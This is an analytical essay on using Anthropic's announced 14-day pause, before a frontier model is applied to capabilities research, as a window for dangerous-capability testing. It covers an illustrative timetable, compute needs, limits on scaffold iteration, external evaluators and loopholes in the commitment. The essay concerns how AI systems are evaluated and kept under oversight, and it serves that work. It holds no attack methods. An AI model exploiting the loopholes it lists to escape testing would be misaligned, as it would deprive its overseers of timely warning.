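Tests under internal conditions take time, and staff usually want to use a new model at once. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a trial that could provide time for testing. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not apply it "to research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei called this a first small step towards a speed limit, but Häggström considers it hopelessly inadequate for that purpose. The two weeks are far more useful as a testing period, especially compared with the 24-hour review that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview.

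The wait came too late for tests to warn Anthropic before it crossed its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it met this threshold. Tests during the wait could still show how close a new model is to replacing the company's researchers, and other developers could copy the arrangement before they reach their own thresholds.

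The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and that more thorough tests near a threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks. METR's 2024 protocol takes about a month and costs a few million dollars. A full assessment would therefore barely fit in the time available. The following illustrative timetable shows how the length of each run limits the work.

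| Days | Work | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Install the staff's set-up, check that it works and run short automated tests | A few hours |
| 3–8 | Three rounds of practice, each with a day for runs and a day to read failures and improve the scaffold | 24 hours |
| 9–11 | Final test at several budgets | 72 hours |
| 12–14 | Read the failures, repeat faulty runs and make the determination | 24 hours |

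Running many copies of the model at once makes the final test possible. Five hundred attempts of 72 hours each would take 36,000 agent-hours, less than twice the total for Anthropic's search of DNA databases, assuming all the agents in that search worked throughout. Attempts that involve research experiments would be harder to accommodate. If each attempt needed eight chips, running all 500 at once would occupy 4,000 chips for three days.

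Extra computers don't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Testers can't improve the scaffold until they have seen how the last version failed, so two weeks allows at most two rounds of five-day runs and leaves little time for analysis. A fault discovered on day 12 could ruin a 72-hour test and leave no time to repeat it. Two weeks is also too short for a project that takes agents a month, and far too short to measure whether the company's pace of progress has doubled.

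Developers can do much of the work before the wait begins. They can write the tasks, time human experts on them and practise with the previous model. They could also tune the scaffold on an unfinished version of the new model. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers are exploring tests on unfinished versions, but that methods for checking whether later training has changed a model's abilities are not yet reliable. The final measurement should therefore use the finished model.

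Outsiders could take part too. Two calendar weeks would give them the same ten business days that METR had with Mythos 5.1. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access much like an employee's. If that access includes the scaffold and private code, they could run or observe tests that METR couldn't run from outside.

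The commitment, as quoted, leaves some gaps. Staff could use the model for other work from the first day, including safety research. Logs of this work would help testers, but agents could be working on sensitive systems before anyone had finished testing what they could do there. A new scaffold for an old model wouldn't start another wait. The wording seems to allow tests of research ability, but a test on a real, unsolved problem might produce a useful improvement, which Anthropic would have to keep from the teams building its next model until the wait was over.

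According to Constantin, Amodei said the period may grow longer. His proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would leave enough time for METR's month-long protocol. In Lifland's model, a wait of that length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, compared with about two weeks for a 14-day wait.

However long the waiting period is, the developer should decide in advance what happens if it ends before the tests are finished. One option, based on METR's rule for uncertain scores, is for staff to either keep waiting or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.
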